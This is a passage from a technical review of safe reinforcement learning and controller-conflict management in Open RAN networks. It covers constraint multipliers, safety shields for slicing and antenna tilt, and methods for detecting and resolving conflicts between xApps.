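new λ = max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustments. In the earlier example, sleep saves 30 percent of the energy and leaves 4 percent of users below target, which is 3 percentage points above the cap. If λ starts at 0, the agent keeps putting the cell to sleep, and with η = 10, λ rises by 0.3 per update. After 25 updates it reaches 7.5, where sleeping scores 0.30 − 7.5 × 0.04 = 0, the same as staying on. Once λ passes 7.5, the agent keeps the cell on, the share of users below target drops to 1 point below the cap, and λ falls by 0.1 per update. Each rise takes three updates to undo, so the cell ends up asleep a quarter of the time.

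That is the best policy under this cap. It saves 7.5 percent of the energy, and the average share of users below target is exactly 1 percent. But 4 percent of users still fall below target whenever the cell sleeps, and they may be the same people each time. To rule that out, an operator would have to cap the share of users below target at every step. The table compares both kinds of cap and includes the option to reduce the cell's power, which saves 12 percent of the energy and leaves 2 percent of users below target.

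| Cap on users below target | Best behaviour | Energy saved | Users below target while saving energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on average | Sleep 25% of the time | 7.5% | 4% |
| 1% at every step | Always stay on | 0% | None |
| 3% on average | Sleep 75% of the time | 22.5% | 4% |
| 3% at every step | Always reduce power | 12% | 2% |

A cap of 1 percent at every step rules out sleep altogether. At 3 percent, the two readings of the cap lead to different actions, so an intent that specifies only "at most 3 percent of users" leaves the developer to choose which reading to use.

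Discounting can also change what the cap means. Many algorithms limit the discounted sum of costs instead of the average. With γ = 0.9, a steady cost of 1 percent adds up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so a developer who entered 0.01 as the cap would let the cell sleep only 2.5 percent of the time.

A cap doesn't help if the KPI counts only connected users and the 4 percent lose their connection. The multiplier then stays at 0 and the cell always sleeps, while the training log shows that the agent met the cap.

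### Constrained slicing

Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues, in *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a multiplier to divide a cell's PRBs among slices. In their system, CMARS, each slice has an agent, and the agents take turns in random order, choosing from the PRBs that remain.

The reward measures only how much of their allocation the slices use. By itself, this would encourage the agents to give every slice too few PRBs, because a slice with too few uses all of them. SLA violations count toward a separate cost, which for each agent is 0.4 times its own slice's violations plus 0.6 times the sum of the other slices' violations. This discourages each agent from taking PRBs that another slice needs.

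Zangooei and colleagues compared CMARS with earlier learning methods in a simulated cell:

| Test | SLA violations | PRBs used |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband and simple devices | 41% fewer | 6% more |
| Low-delay slices added | 80% fewer | 20% more |
| Many slices | 50% fewer | 9% more |

They also built a similar system that replaced the constraint with a large reward penalty for violations. In the tests that added low-delay slices, this version used 16.7 percent fewer PRBs but had 43 percent more violations. In tests with only broadband and simple devices, both versions had few violations. The two systems also used different training algorithms and rewards for PRB use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

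With many slices, CMARS violated SLAs early in training, but violations later fell close to zero. The method is generally prone to early violations because the multiplier rises only after the agent exceeds the cap. Zangooei and colleagues therefore intend CMARS to be trained in a simulator, a pilot network or a digital twin. Once training stops, the multiplier has no further effect, and nothing checks the policy's actions when traffic changes.

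### Comparing the agent with a safe baseline

An agent trained offline may also have to keep learning on the live network. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein, 2023) explains that recovering from an unfamiliar situation can take thousands of learning steps, during which service can suffer.

A shield limits the damage an agent can do by blocking or adjusting its unsafe actions. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the shield can hide the unsafe ones (masking). If the action is a number, such as a share of spectrum, the shield can move it to the nearest safe value (projection). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the agent learn from both the action it proposed and the one the shield carried out. Otherwise, an agent that proposed putting a cell to sleep and was overruled would credit sleep with the good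 service that came from keeping the cell on.

Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues at Ericsson developed an early shield for antenna tilt, described in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020). They define an action as safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline with acceptable performance. Their two baselines were a rule-based algorithm already used to tilt antennas and a model trained on past tilt changes. At each step, the agent and the baselines each propose to tilt the antenna up, tilt it down or leave it alone, and the shield chooses among the proposals.

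Aumayr and colleagues tested two ways of choosing between proposed changes. The first uses a neural network to predict coverage, capacity and interference after each change, and picks the proposal with the best predicted result. The second picks the baseline's proposal with probability k and the agent's otherwise. It starts with k close to 1 and lowers it by 0.1 whenever the average reward over the last two episodes is at least as high as the average over the previous two.

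In a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users, an agent without a shield began with much worse coverage than the baseline. Agents with either kind of shield stayed close to the baseline from the start. The agent shielded by predictions slightly outperformed the baseline early on, and the other agent moved ahead as it took over from the baseline.

The second method doesn't examine the agent's actions. After about ten reductions, k reaches zero and the agent has full control. The published formula can only lower k, so the baseline wouldn't regain any control if the agent later performed badly. Both methods also need a good baseline. Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge that without one, the shield can't determine whether a proposal is safe enough. If the existing rules leave a road without coverage, an agent that does the same counts as safe.

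### Blocking actions with temporal logic

Another Ericsson team based its shield on the operator's intent instead of a baseline. *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) expresses that intent in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Always high coverage" requires high coverage at every step, while "eventually high coverage" requires it at some step, however late.

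Software first translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that accepts exactly the sequences of events that satisfy the formula. It then builds a model of the network from records of the agent's training in a simulator. Each record gives a network state, an action and the next state. To build the model, the software sorts each KPI into a few ranges and estimates how often each action leads from one combination of ranges to another.

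To keep the model small, the software includes only the KPIs in the intent. If each KPI is divided into ten ranges, three KPIs give 1,000 combinations, whereas 15 would give a million billion. Leaving out the other KPIs may make the predictions less accurate, but Nikou and colleagues left this effect for future work.

Next, the software combines the network model with an automaton for the opposite of the intent. Any path that this combination accepts breaks the intent, and a graph search finds those paths. When the agent proposes a tilt, the shield blocks it if the model's estimated chance of the tilt leading to such a path is at least 10 percent. For example, if the records contain 50 cases in which an antenna in a similar state tilted down, and coverage was lost in six of them, the estimated risk is 12 percent and the shield blocks the tilt.

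For one intent, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76 to 81.6 percent, leaving almost a fifth unsafe. Nikou and colleagues also report that the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. They note that a lower threshold would make the shield stricter. At a threshold of 10 percent, risk can build up over many actions. If ten actions each had an independent 9 percent chance of breaking the intent, the chance that at least one broke it would be 61 percent.

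Shielding also raised the total reward by 68.5 percent, which suggests that safety doesn't always reduce performance. However, the reported totals are positive, and the published reward formula can never give a positive number, so it is unclear exactly what improved.

The published intents show that meaning can be lost even in formal logic. One description specifies that the antenna "never overshoots", meaning its signal never reaches too far into other cells, but the formula requires only that it eventually not overshoot. An antenna could interfere with neighbouring cells for hours and still satisfy the formula by stopping once. Another formula requires good signal, quality and coverage at all times, but its description requires only that they never all be bad together. The figures of 76 and 81.6 percent come from tests of this second intent, so what counts as a safe state in those tests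 depends on whether the software followed the formula or the description.

### Shields since 2025

Later work has made shields respond to changing targets and tested them on real equipment. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) combines a limit on average delay with a limit for each decision. Its agent divides a cell's spectrum among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming slices every 100 milliseconds. The agent's reward includes a sigmoid function of each slice's delay, which discourages high average delay. A second model predicts the delay from each proposed division, and a safety layer replaces any division predicted to exceed a slice's limit.

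When the model predicts that the agent's proposed division of spectrum is unsafe, the safety layer replaces it with the closest division that the model predicts to be safe. Suppose the agent proposes 50 percent for video, 20 for voice and 30 for gaming, and the predicted gaming delay is too high. If 45/20/35 and 30/20/50 are both predicted to be safe, the layer chooses the first because it changes the agent's plan less, so it is more likely to keep the plan's spectrum savings.

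In simulation, SafeSlice broke the per-decision limits up to 93 percent less often than the agents it was compared with. It used more spectrum than an agent with the same reward and no safety layer, but that agent failed to meet the average delay limit in every type of test. An agent trained with a multiplier did well when conditions resembled its training and poorly when traffic or the delay limit changed. SafeSlice used up to 22 percent less spectrum than this agent.

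The safety layer depends on accurate delay predictions, but its predictions had a typical error of 4.42 ms. The gaming limit was 10 ms in some tests and 5 ms in others, so to allow for one typical error, the layer would have to keep the predicted delay below 5.58 ms or 0.58 ms, respectively. SafeSlice performed worse under the stricter limit, and Nagib and colleagues suggest prediction error as a possible reason. The limit applies to the average delay of a slice's users, so one player could have a much longer delay without triggering a replacement.

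Lu, Yan and colleagues (*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested a shield on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. Their system, DeRAN, converts a trained agent into short formulas that an engineer can read. For slicing, the formulas calculate each slice's share from four quantities, such as broadband demand and channel quality. The conversion copies the agent's choices without checking whether they are allowed, so the shield then checks the result in two stages.

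The first stage applies fixed rules, such as scaling down the slices' shares if they add up to more than the cell has. In the second stage, a small neural network estimates the risk that users will miss their service targets. If the risk is too high, DeRAN searches a store of past decisions that turned out well and reuses the one made in the most similar conditions. The table shows the results for slicing.

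| Version | Reward relative to original agent | Users below throughput target | Users above delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no shield | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN, both stages | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN, no fixed rules | 76% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| DeRAN, no stored decisions | 75% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| DeRAN, no shield | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Neural network instead of formulas, both stages | 87% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

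Removing the shield lowers DeRAN's already reduced reward further, so the shield doesn't appear to cause the loss. The readable formulas account for some of it, since a neural network with the same inputs and shield reached 87 percent. The tests didn't include the original agent with a shield, so they don't show how much reward it would lose.

The stored decisions also helped with handovers. Without them, the 99th-percentile delay rose from 135 to 265 ms, partly because phones sometimes switched back and forth between cells. The safeguard is weaker in unfamiliar conditions because the published version of the search always returns the closest past decision, even if nothing in the store is very similar.

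Other recent work makes shields easier to build and adds a check after the action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates a shield from a model and a safety rule, then masks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In a simple grid world, shielded agents with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent still broke the rule a few times. An unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

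*SlicePlanner* (2026) checks whether a new division of spectrum is feasible before applying it, then reverses the change if the measured result fails a second check. The reversal can correct a bad prediction, but only after users have felt its effects. In simulation, the method had the fewest total violations of those compared and recovered fastest from a traffic spike. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone recovered more slowly from traffic unlike its training data.

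### Describing and steering an agent with EXPLORA

A shield needs a rule about what to avoid. An operator may instead want to know what a trained agent tends to do and push it towards a particular goal. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for both tasks and tests it on agents that choose each slice's number of PRBs and scheduling method.

EXPLORA builds a graph of the agent's behaviour. Each point is an action the agent has taken, with a record of the throughput, packets sent and waiting data that followed. Lines connect consecutive actions. By comparing the records at either end of a line, EXPLORA can summarise what the agent's changes usually do. To hold throughput steady, for example, one agent tended to keep the same PRBs and change the scheduling method. It also tended to repeat an action when the KPIs weren't changing.

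EXPLORA produced these explanations in 2.3 seconds on average. A widely used method that scores the importance of each input took 26 hours, and its scores referred to compressed data instead of KPIs an engineer would recognise. EXPLORA's explanations describe the effects of actions but don't show how the neural network reached its decisions.

The graph can also supply replacement actions. EXPLORA runs as an xApp, and the near-real-time RIC sends it the agent's commands before they reach the base station. If the operator wants higher throughput, EXPLORA looks for an alternative when the proposed action seems likely, based on past records, to earn less than the recent average reward. From the actions that have previously followed the last action, it picks the one with the highest recorded throughput and substitutes it if that throughput is higher than for the agent's choice. Under a second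 rule, EXPLORA looks for a higher reward instead.

A third rule replaces actions that have a high expected reward with actions that have a lower one. Fiandrino and colleagues applied it to an agent meant to favour low delay, and it substantially shortened the longest queues with little change in throughput. This suggests that the agent's reward poorly reflected the delay the operator wanted.

On an emulated network with 42 users, steering raised median throughput by 4 percent and improved the tail of the distribution by 10 percent. But steering doesn't guarantee any user a minimum throughput. The throughput rule always favours broadband, so an operator who also runs a hospital slice would need a separate limit to protect it. EXPLORA can choose only from actions it has recorded, and those records may be misleading if traffic has since changed.

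### Missing rules and empty choices

A shield enforces only the rules someone has written. If the operator forgot to require coverage on a quiet road, a shield that only limits slow service could approve switching off the only cell there. Adding a rule against this helps only if the shield has an accurate coverage map. Model checking can search every path in a model, and a digital twin can predict an action's effects in more detail, but neither would add the missing rule.

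The model behind a shield can be wrong even when the rule is right. Suppose a tilt change causes a coverage gap 20 percent of the time, but the records contain only five attempts. There is about a one in three chance that none of the five caused a gap. If none did, the shield would estimate the risk as zero and allow the change. A developer could make the shield block any action with too few records, but this would also block useful actions that the agent has rarely tried.

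Strict rules can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose a cell fails while its neighbour is asleep, and 3 percent of users will be below target if the agent wakes the neighbour and 7 percent if it doesn't. A cap of 1 percent at every step forbids both options. Waking the neighbour is clearly better, but a shield that only labels actions as safe or unsafe labels both unsafe and can't rank them.

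Published designs differ in how they handle cases with no safe option. SafeSlice's algorithm picks the closest safe action but doesn't specify what to do if there is none. DeRAN falls back on a stored decision. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021) includes a step that modifies or relaxes the intent when the model contains no safe path. In the Ericsson system, people did this by trial and error. Relaxing an intent determines which users will get worse service, so an operator may prefer to rank its limits in advance, for example with emergency call coverage first and the energy target last.

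A shield that checks one controller can miss harm that two controllers cause together. If two cells cover the same street and a different xApp controls each, each shield may allow its cell to sleep because the other is still on, and the street has no signal once both commands take effect.

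## How conflicts between controllers are detected

Suppose an operator allows at most 3 percent of a site's users to fall below their throughput target. One xApp lowers a cell's transmit power, which leaves 2 percent of users below target. Another moves PRBs to a low-delay slice, which leaves a different 2 percent below target. Each xApp stays within the limit when a developer tests it alone, but together they leave 4 percent of users below target. The effects don't always add up so simply. In the earlier example of two cells covering one street, either cell can sleep without harm, but both can't sleep at the same time.

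Two controllers can also stop each other from reaching their goals. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran one xApp that maximises throughput and another that saves energy on an emulated network. When both ran together, they kept reversing each other's allocations. Broadband users got about half the median throughput of about 4 Mbps that the throughput xApp gave them alone, and the network used more than the roughly 5 of 50 PRBs that the energy xApp used alone.

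### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter differently. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives the example of an xApp that assigns a user to one cell just before another xApp assigns the same user to a different cell. Only the later decision takes effect, and the first xApp may misjudge the effect of its own decision. A learned controller that is still training would then learn from a result it didn't cause.

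In an indirect conflict, xApps change different parameters that affect the same part of the network. If one xApp tilts an antenna and another changes the cell individual offset, both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells. The boundary can swing back and forth as each xApp reacts to the other.

An implicit conflict is a side effect that nobody had linked to its cause. Wadud and colleagues describe an energy-saving xApp that turns off one of a cell's carriers, the blocks of spectrum it transmits on. The cell then has fewer PRBs and becomes congested. A second xApp, which manages service quality, detects the drop in throughput but has no information about the cause.

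Sources agree on what a direct conflict is but distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts differently. Wadud and colleagues call a conflict implicit if the applications share neither a parameter nor a registered group of related parameters. Brach del Prever and colleagues call it implicit if nobody can observe the dependency. Under either definition, the carrier example could become indirect once an engineer establishes and records that turning off a carrier removes PRBs, although nothing in the network has changed. PACIFISTA therefore merges the two types and classifies conflicts by structure. In a parameter conflict, one parameter constrains another, as when switching off a base station forces its transmit power to zero. In a KPI conflict, two parameters affect the same KPI.

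Software can stop a conflict before it affects users only if someone has recorded the link between the parameters involved.

### Conflicts within and between RICs

Most research covers conflicts between applications in the same RIC, such as two xApps that control one cell. Conflicts can also arise between RICs and between layers. Two near-real-time RICs that control neighbouring areas may keep handing the same phone back to each other's cells. An xApp can act against an rApp's policy within a second, before the rApp has updated it. An xApp and a dApp can also make conflicting decisions about the same PRBs.

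Any of the three conflict types can occur in any of these places. The two RICs above are in direct conflict over one phone, but neither has access to the other's commands. Adamczyk and Kliks propose that near-real-time RICs share their current control decisions through the non-real-time RIC. Wadud and colleagues found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between RICs, so operators depend on management interfaces or separate agreements.

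### The Conflict Mitigation Framework

Adamczyk and Kliks designed their framework for the near-real-time RIC. Every control message from an xApp passes through it before reaching a base station, which adds some delay. For each message, a database stores:

- the time and the xApp that sent the message
- the user, cell or connection it targets
- the parameters it changes
- how long the xApp expects the change to last

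The database also holds groups of parameters that influence the same part of the network. An operator can define these groups by hand, a standard can supply them, or software can learn them while the network runs.

Suppose a load-balancing xApp lowers cell 14's offset at 10:00:00 for an expected 30 seconds. The table shows how the framework would treat three possible actions by another xApp five seconds later.

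| Action in cell 14 | What triggers the check | What the framework finds |
|---|---|---|
| Change the offset | The new message | Same cell and same parameter: direct conflict |
| Tilt the antenna | The new message | Same cell and same parameter group: indirect conflict |
| Turn off a carrier | A later drop in throughput | Recent changes that might explain the drop: possible implicit conflict |

For direct and indirect conflicts, the framework identifies both xApps from the stored messages before the new change takes effect. For implicit conflicts, it has to wait until its monitoring component detects that a KPI has deteriorated. It then looks for recent changes that correlate with the deterioration and adds one to a counter for each. Once a counter passes a threshold, the framework reports the xApps involved, but by then users may have experienced several drops in performance.

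The counters could also point to the wrong application. An xApp that acts every second will have acted shortly before every drop in throughput, whatever caused the drop. Adamczyk and Kliks do not specify how to measure the correlation or where to set the threshold.

The check for direct conflicts compares targets and parameters but not values, so it can raise unnecessary alarms. For example, it would flag two xApps that both lower the offset. An October 2026 preprint by Zolghadr and colleagues, which Wadud and colleagues review, examines when controllers can safely share a parameter if they act only when a KPI leaves an acceptable range. If one controller accepts a cell load of 40 to 60 percent and another accepts 50 to 70 percent, a load of 55 percent satisfies both. Simulations supported the method for this kind of controller, but they don't show that it works for learned policies in general.

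### Tests in simulation and over the air

Adamczyk and Kliks simulated 19 base stations and 380 moving users. One xApp adjusted handover timing and margins, and another adjusted cell offsets to balance load. When the framework found a conflict, it prioritized the xApp the researchers had chosen for that run.

Compared with using no framework, favouring the handover xApp reduced handovers by more than 7 percent but increased blocked calls. Favouring the load-balancing xApp reduced blocked calls by more than 7 percent but increased handovers and radio link failures. These figures measure the effect of detecting a conflict and then settling it in a particular way, not how many conflicts the framework missed or how many alarms were false. The two xApps changed different parameters, so the conflicts were indirect, and the researchers didn't test the implicit detector.

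*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested direct conflicts with real radio signals, one base station and three phones. Two xApps set the PRB shares of two slices every 10 seconds. One always divided the PRBs equally, and the other favoured a priority slice according to how many users that slice had.

With one phone on each slice, both xApps calculated a 50 percent share of the physical resource blocks (PRBs). When a third phone joined the priority slice, one xApp's formula gave that slice about 58 percent while the other's stayed at 50, so the conflict appeared only after the number of users changed. In one run without the framework, throughput for the phone on the ordinary slice swung between about 10 and 24 Mbps, much more than an 8-point difference in PRB share would suggest.

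The standard deviation of throughput averaged 2.96 Mbps over ten runs without the framework and 0.65 Mbps over ten runs with it, a 78 percent reduction. The framework always favoured the xApp that prioritised one slice, which stopped the allocations from alternating. The researchers had built this conflict themselves, so detection was easy. The test didn't include unfamiliar xApps or hidden dependencies.

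### What the Working Group 3 report specifies

The O-RAN Alliance's Working Group 3, which is responsible for the near-real-time RIC and the E2 interface, published a technical report called *Conflict Mitigation* in October 2024. According to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), the group's reports define the three conflict types and give general procedures for detecting, resolving and avoiding them. The reports also set requirements for solutions but deliberately don't prescribe a machine-learning algorithm or a way to evaluate one.

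The 2024 report mainly covers conflicts inside one near-real-time RIC, and Sultana and colleagues note that it doesn't validate its proposed solutions in realistic deployments. Two vendors could follow its procedures but define different parameter groups, and so disagree about whether a conflict exists.

Wadud and colleagues describe an ETSI specification that lets the RIC request help detecting conflicts from the xApps involved or from separate helper xApps. The vendor decides which help to use. The O-RAN Alliance's October 2026 release also lists conflict management for A1 policies and configuration changes, but the standards still don't define a common classifier for all the interfaces.

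### PACIFISTA's profiles and graphs

The Conflict Mitigation Framework starts checking for conflicts once xApps are sending commands, while PACIFISTA looks for them before an operator deploys the applications. PACIFISTA first runs each application alone in a test environment and records its settings and the resulting KPIs. It uses these records to build a statistical profile of the application for each set of conditions, such as a certain number of users and level of traffic.

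PACIFISTA then builds a graph with links from applications to the parameters they control, and from parameters to the KPIs they affect. The developer of each application lists its parameters. If two applications link to the same parameter, they may be in direct conflict. If they control different parameters that link to the same KPI, they may be in a KPI conflict.

The graph shows only that a conflict is possible. To estimate its severity, PACIFISTA compares the applications' profiles. If an energy xApp gives a slice at most 10 PRBs for 90 percent of the time, and a throughput xApp does so for 5 percent of the time, the gap between their cumulative distribution curves at 10 PRBs is 0.85. The largest such gap, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, shows whether two profiles differ, but it quickly approaches its maximum of 1. PACIFISTA therefore measures severity from the area between the curves.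 In one comparison, two pairs of xApps had largest gaps of 0.98 and 1.00 for PRBs, but area-based distances of 0.49 and 0.81.

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested eight xApps on an emulator with one base station and six users. A pair with a severity of 0.21 reduced broadband throughput by about 16 percent, and a pair with 0.59 reduced it by about 32 percent. The same xApps barely affected the low-delay slice, which had so little traffic that even a small share of PRBs was enough. Three learned xApps from Tsampazi and colleagues, all trained towards the same goals, generally conflicted less.

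These results don't include an accuracy rate or a comparison with another detection method. The five xApps used to produce the severity figures above, including the throughput and energy xApps from the opening example, drew their allocations at random around fixed averages. The figures therefore show the effect of opposing settings, but not how two learned controllers would adapt to each other.

PACIFISTA must profile applications again when conditions differ substantially from those it tested. Its severity score could also miss conflicts between applications that behave alike. For example, suppose a street has two cells, and two energy-saving xApps each put a different one to sleep. Their KPI profiles could be identical when each is tested alone, because the other cell stays on. Their severity score would then be zero, even though running both would leave the street without a signal. Testing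 the xApps together could reveal the conflict, but 20 applications form 190 pairs, and each pair would need tests under several conditions.

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, estimate the result of running two xApps together without testing every combination of timings. They assume that the latest command determines the setting, so an xApp that acts more often has more influence. Each profile gets the weight

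wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂ + …)

where τᵢ is the time between that xApp's commands. If the energy xApp in the earlier example acts every 2 seconds and the throughput xApp every 10 seconds, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The slice should then have at most 10 PRBs for 5/6 × 90 + 1/6 × 5, or about 76, percent of the time.

The researchers compared such predictions with measurements for one pair of xApps at three combinations of timings. The largest gap between the predicted and measured distributions was 0.17 for throughput and 0.45 for PRBs. The PRB figure means that, for some number of PRBs, the predicted share of time at or below that number was off by 45 percentage points. The energy xApp kept enough PRBs to meet demand and changed its allocation in small steps, so the network rarely reached the low values in its profile.

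This evidence covers new timings, but not new applications or traffic. The method assumes that each xApp makes similar decisions whether or not the other is present. Controllers that react strongly to each other, which are the most likely to cause instability, would violate that assumption.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic conflicts

Real networks provide few labelled conflicts, so *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* uses a program called GenC to generate them. GenC creates artificial xApps, parameters and KPIs, then repeatedly changes a parameter and calculates the effect on the KPIs. When a KPI falls below its target, a set of rules labels the event as a direct, indirect or implicit conflict, or as no conflict.

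The researchers generated a million time steps for each of five network sizes, from 5 to 50 xApps, and trained three classifiers. The first was a graph neural network, which learns from the links between xApps, parameters and KPIs. The second was a Bi-LSTM, which learns patterns in sequences. The third was a graph neural network trained with extra artificial examples of the rare classes. The table shows the results for 10 xApps with a medium level of conflict.

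| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 97.0% | 66.6% |
| Bi-LSTM | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| Graph neural network with extra rare examples | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Accuracy is misleading here because only 5 to 7 percent of events in the medium setting were conflicts. A classifier that always predicted "no conflict" would be right at least 93 percent of the time. Macro-averaged F1 accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights each class equally, so it reflects how often the basic graph network confuses or misses rare conflicts.

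The baseline scores 100 percent because it is the rule set that produced the labels. The classifiers can match these rules, but that isn't evidence that the rules are right. GenC creates implicit conflicts by changing parameters that belong to no xApp. In the paper's example of an implicit conflict, however, an energy-saving xApp lowers transmit power in cells to which a load-balancing xApp is sending users. The energy-saving xApp controls that power, so the published rules would mislabel the event as an indirect conflict or as no conflict, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn the same mistake.

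A second test simulated 13 cells in central Dublin with 117 users. The basic graph network was 99.05 percent accurate and the other two classifiers reached 100 percent, but all three only had to recognise direct conflicts over transmit power. The learned classifiers took about 0.12 milliseconds per event and the rules took 0.41. Both times are far below the near-real-time RIC's 10-millisecond minimum, so the extra speed would matter mainly in much larger systems.

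A new xApp or KPI requires retraining. Some graph methods are designed to reduce the need for prior knowledge. Wadud and colleagues' survey describes one by Zolghadr and colleagues that learns from measurements over time which parameters affect which KPIs. The method still needs the RIC's subscription records to identify which xApps are involved, and its evaluation also used synthetic data.

### Explanations, causes and changing conditions

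When a KPI falls, the cause may be an application, heavier traffic or worse radio conditions. The survey covers several methods that try to distinguish these causes. One of them, XAI4C, uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. XAI4C calculates distances between these contributions, and a classifier made of many decision trees uses the distances to recognise a KPI conflict after it has occurred. XAI4C was evaluated in a simulation that included a slicing controller trained on emulator data. The survey gives no accuracy figure, baseline or result for unfamiliar conditions, but it lists the amount of computation XAI4C needs as a challenge.

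A large SHAP value for a parameter doesn't prove that the parameter caused a KPI to change. Sharma and colleagues (2025) therefore use SHAP only to propose links, which they arrange in a causal graph. They then estimate each parameter's effect, both on average and under different conditions. Their synthetic experiment doesn't show that the assumptions behind the causal estimates hold, and they don't report how accurately their method detects conflicting xApps in a realistic network.

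Riggio (2026) proposes a method for finding which rApp caused a KPI change. The method finds when the KPI shifted, tests which earlier actions help predict the shift, and compares the change in affected parts of the network with the change in unaffected parts. Suppose throughput falls by 12 percent in cells that an rApp adjusted and by 9 percent in similar cells that it left alone. Assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the rApp caused only 3 percentage points of the fall. If the evidence can't show which of two rApps was responsible, the method reports shared responsibility. Riggio tested it in simulation.

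ORCA, by Kwon and Zhang (2026), addresses detectors that become unreliable when conditions change. It estimates which measurements matter in a reference environment. When it detects a different environment, language-model agents revise those estimates without collecting new data. In a simulator with 32 kinds of environment, ORCA reduced one measure of error by 60.7 percent and another by 65.1 percent, compared with extrapolation and with a language model alone.

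Those errors concern the importance of each measurement, not the detection of conflicts. ORCA also accepts or rejects requests one at a time and doesn't analyse how two applications interact. Its test of unfamiliar conditions is the most direct among these methods, but doesn't show how many conflicts ORCA would find in them.

### Evidence from simulations and testbeds

About two thirds of the 106 papers in Wadud and colleagues' survey rely on simulation, including all 19 papers on self-organising networks, 10 of the 15 on cognitive autonomous networks and 41 of the 71 on O-RAN. Another 19 O-RAN papers used a working controller or a testbed, and five used recorded data. In one of those five, Armstrong and colleagues used an operator's records from about 800 cells to predict how a configuration change would affect KPIs, but they didn't control a real network.

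An October 2026 preprint by Sinha and colleagues uses rules to find allocations that can't be satisfied together, and adds a test with five commercial phones. For example, one application might limit a slice to 20 physical resource blocks (PRBs) while another guarantees five of its users 5 PRBs each, which would require 25. Arithmetic can detect this conflict before anyone loses service. The study covers direct and indirect conflicts in one combination of slicing and scheduling, so it doesn't address unrecorded side effects.

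The survey's tables list 13 papers that cover implicit conflicts, and 12 of them used simulation. The other, PACIFISTA, used an emulator and doesn't analyze implicit and indirect conflicts separately. Wadud and colleagues found no study that detected an unrecorded side effect on a physical RIC, identified its cause, applied a correction and confirmed that the network recovered.

Detecting conflicts is difficult partly because they are hard to label reliably. A rise in traffic can produce the same drop in throughput as a badly timed command, and there is no shared benchmark for any of the three conflict types. Researchers can create labelled cases by deliberately causing conflicts, but only for side effects they already know how to produce.

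## How conflicts between controllers are resolved

Once software has detected a conflict, it still has to decide which setting the base station will use. Suppose an energy xApp and a coverage xApp disagree about a cell's transmit power, and each scores three settings from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal):

| Transmit power | Energy score | Coverage score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
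| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

Maximizing the sum of the xApps' scores results in low power. Maximizing the product results in medium power, because a low score for either xApp reduces the product. Giving coverage priority results in high power.

Both rules use the same scores, so the scores can't be used to decide which rule is right. An operator that sums the scores accepts poor coverage if the energy saving is large enough, while one that gives coverage priority rejects that trade however large the saving. Installing a resolution rule therefore specifies the operator's priorities, even if the rule is only a vendor's default.

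### Fixed priority

The simplest rule is to rank the xApps and apply the higher-ranked one's command. It needs no predictions and has some of the best practical evidence. Wadud and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have tested priority rules on physical RICs, whereas most of the bargaining and learning methods covered in the survey have run only in simulation.

The ranking determines which users or goals lose out. In Adamczyk and Kliks' simulation, the network had either fewer handovers or fewer blocked calls, depending on which xApp was favoured. A fixed ranking also does not account for how much each side gains or loses. In the power example, a rule that puts coverage first would still select high power if medium power scored 0.89 for coverage, lowering the energy score by 0.4 to raise the coverage score by 0.01.

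Without any rule, timing acts as the priority, because the latest command usually takes effect.

Adamczyk and Kliks later trained a more flexible resolver, ACCoRD, which can accept a command, adjust it gradually, or reject it and impose a waiting period. At medium and high load, it had the lowest penalty score of the methods compared, according to the survey. The simulations covered only one indirect conflict, between handover and load balancing.

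### Bargaining and QACM

Under a bargaining rule, each application reports how it scores the possible settings, and a coordinator combines the scores with a formula to find a compromise. Choosing the setting with the highest product of scores, as in the table, maximises what economists call Nash social welfare. Several designs for cognitive autonomous networks use this formula.

An operator can add weights by raising each score to a power:

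combined score = (energy score)^a × (coverage score)^b

Medium power is best when the weights are equal. High power is best only if b is about four times a, and low power is best once a is more than about 1.6 times b. According to the survey, a weighted version by Banerjee and colleagues improved results by up to 7.7 percent in an artificial example with two functions, but by only 2 percent in a simulated network in Hamburg. A later version derived the weights from each function's influence on the result and improved results by up to 9.18 percent.

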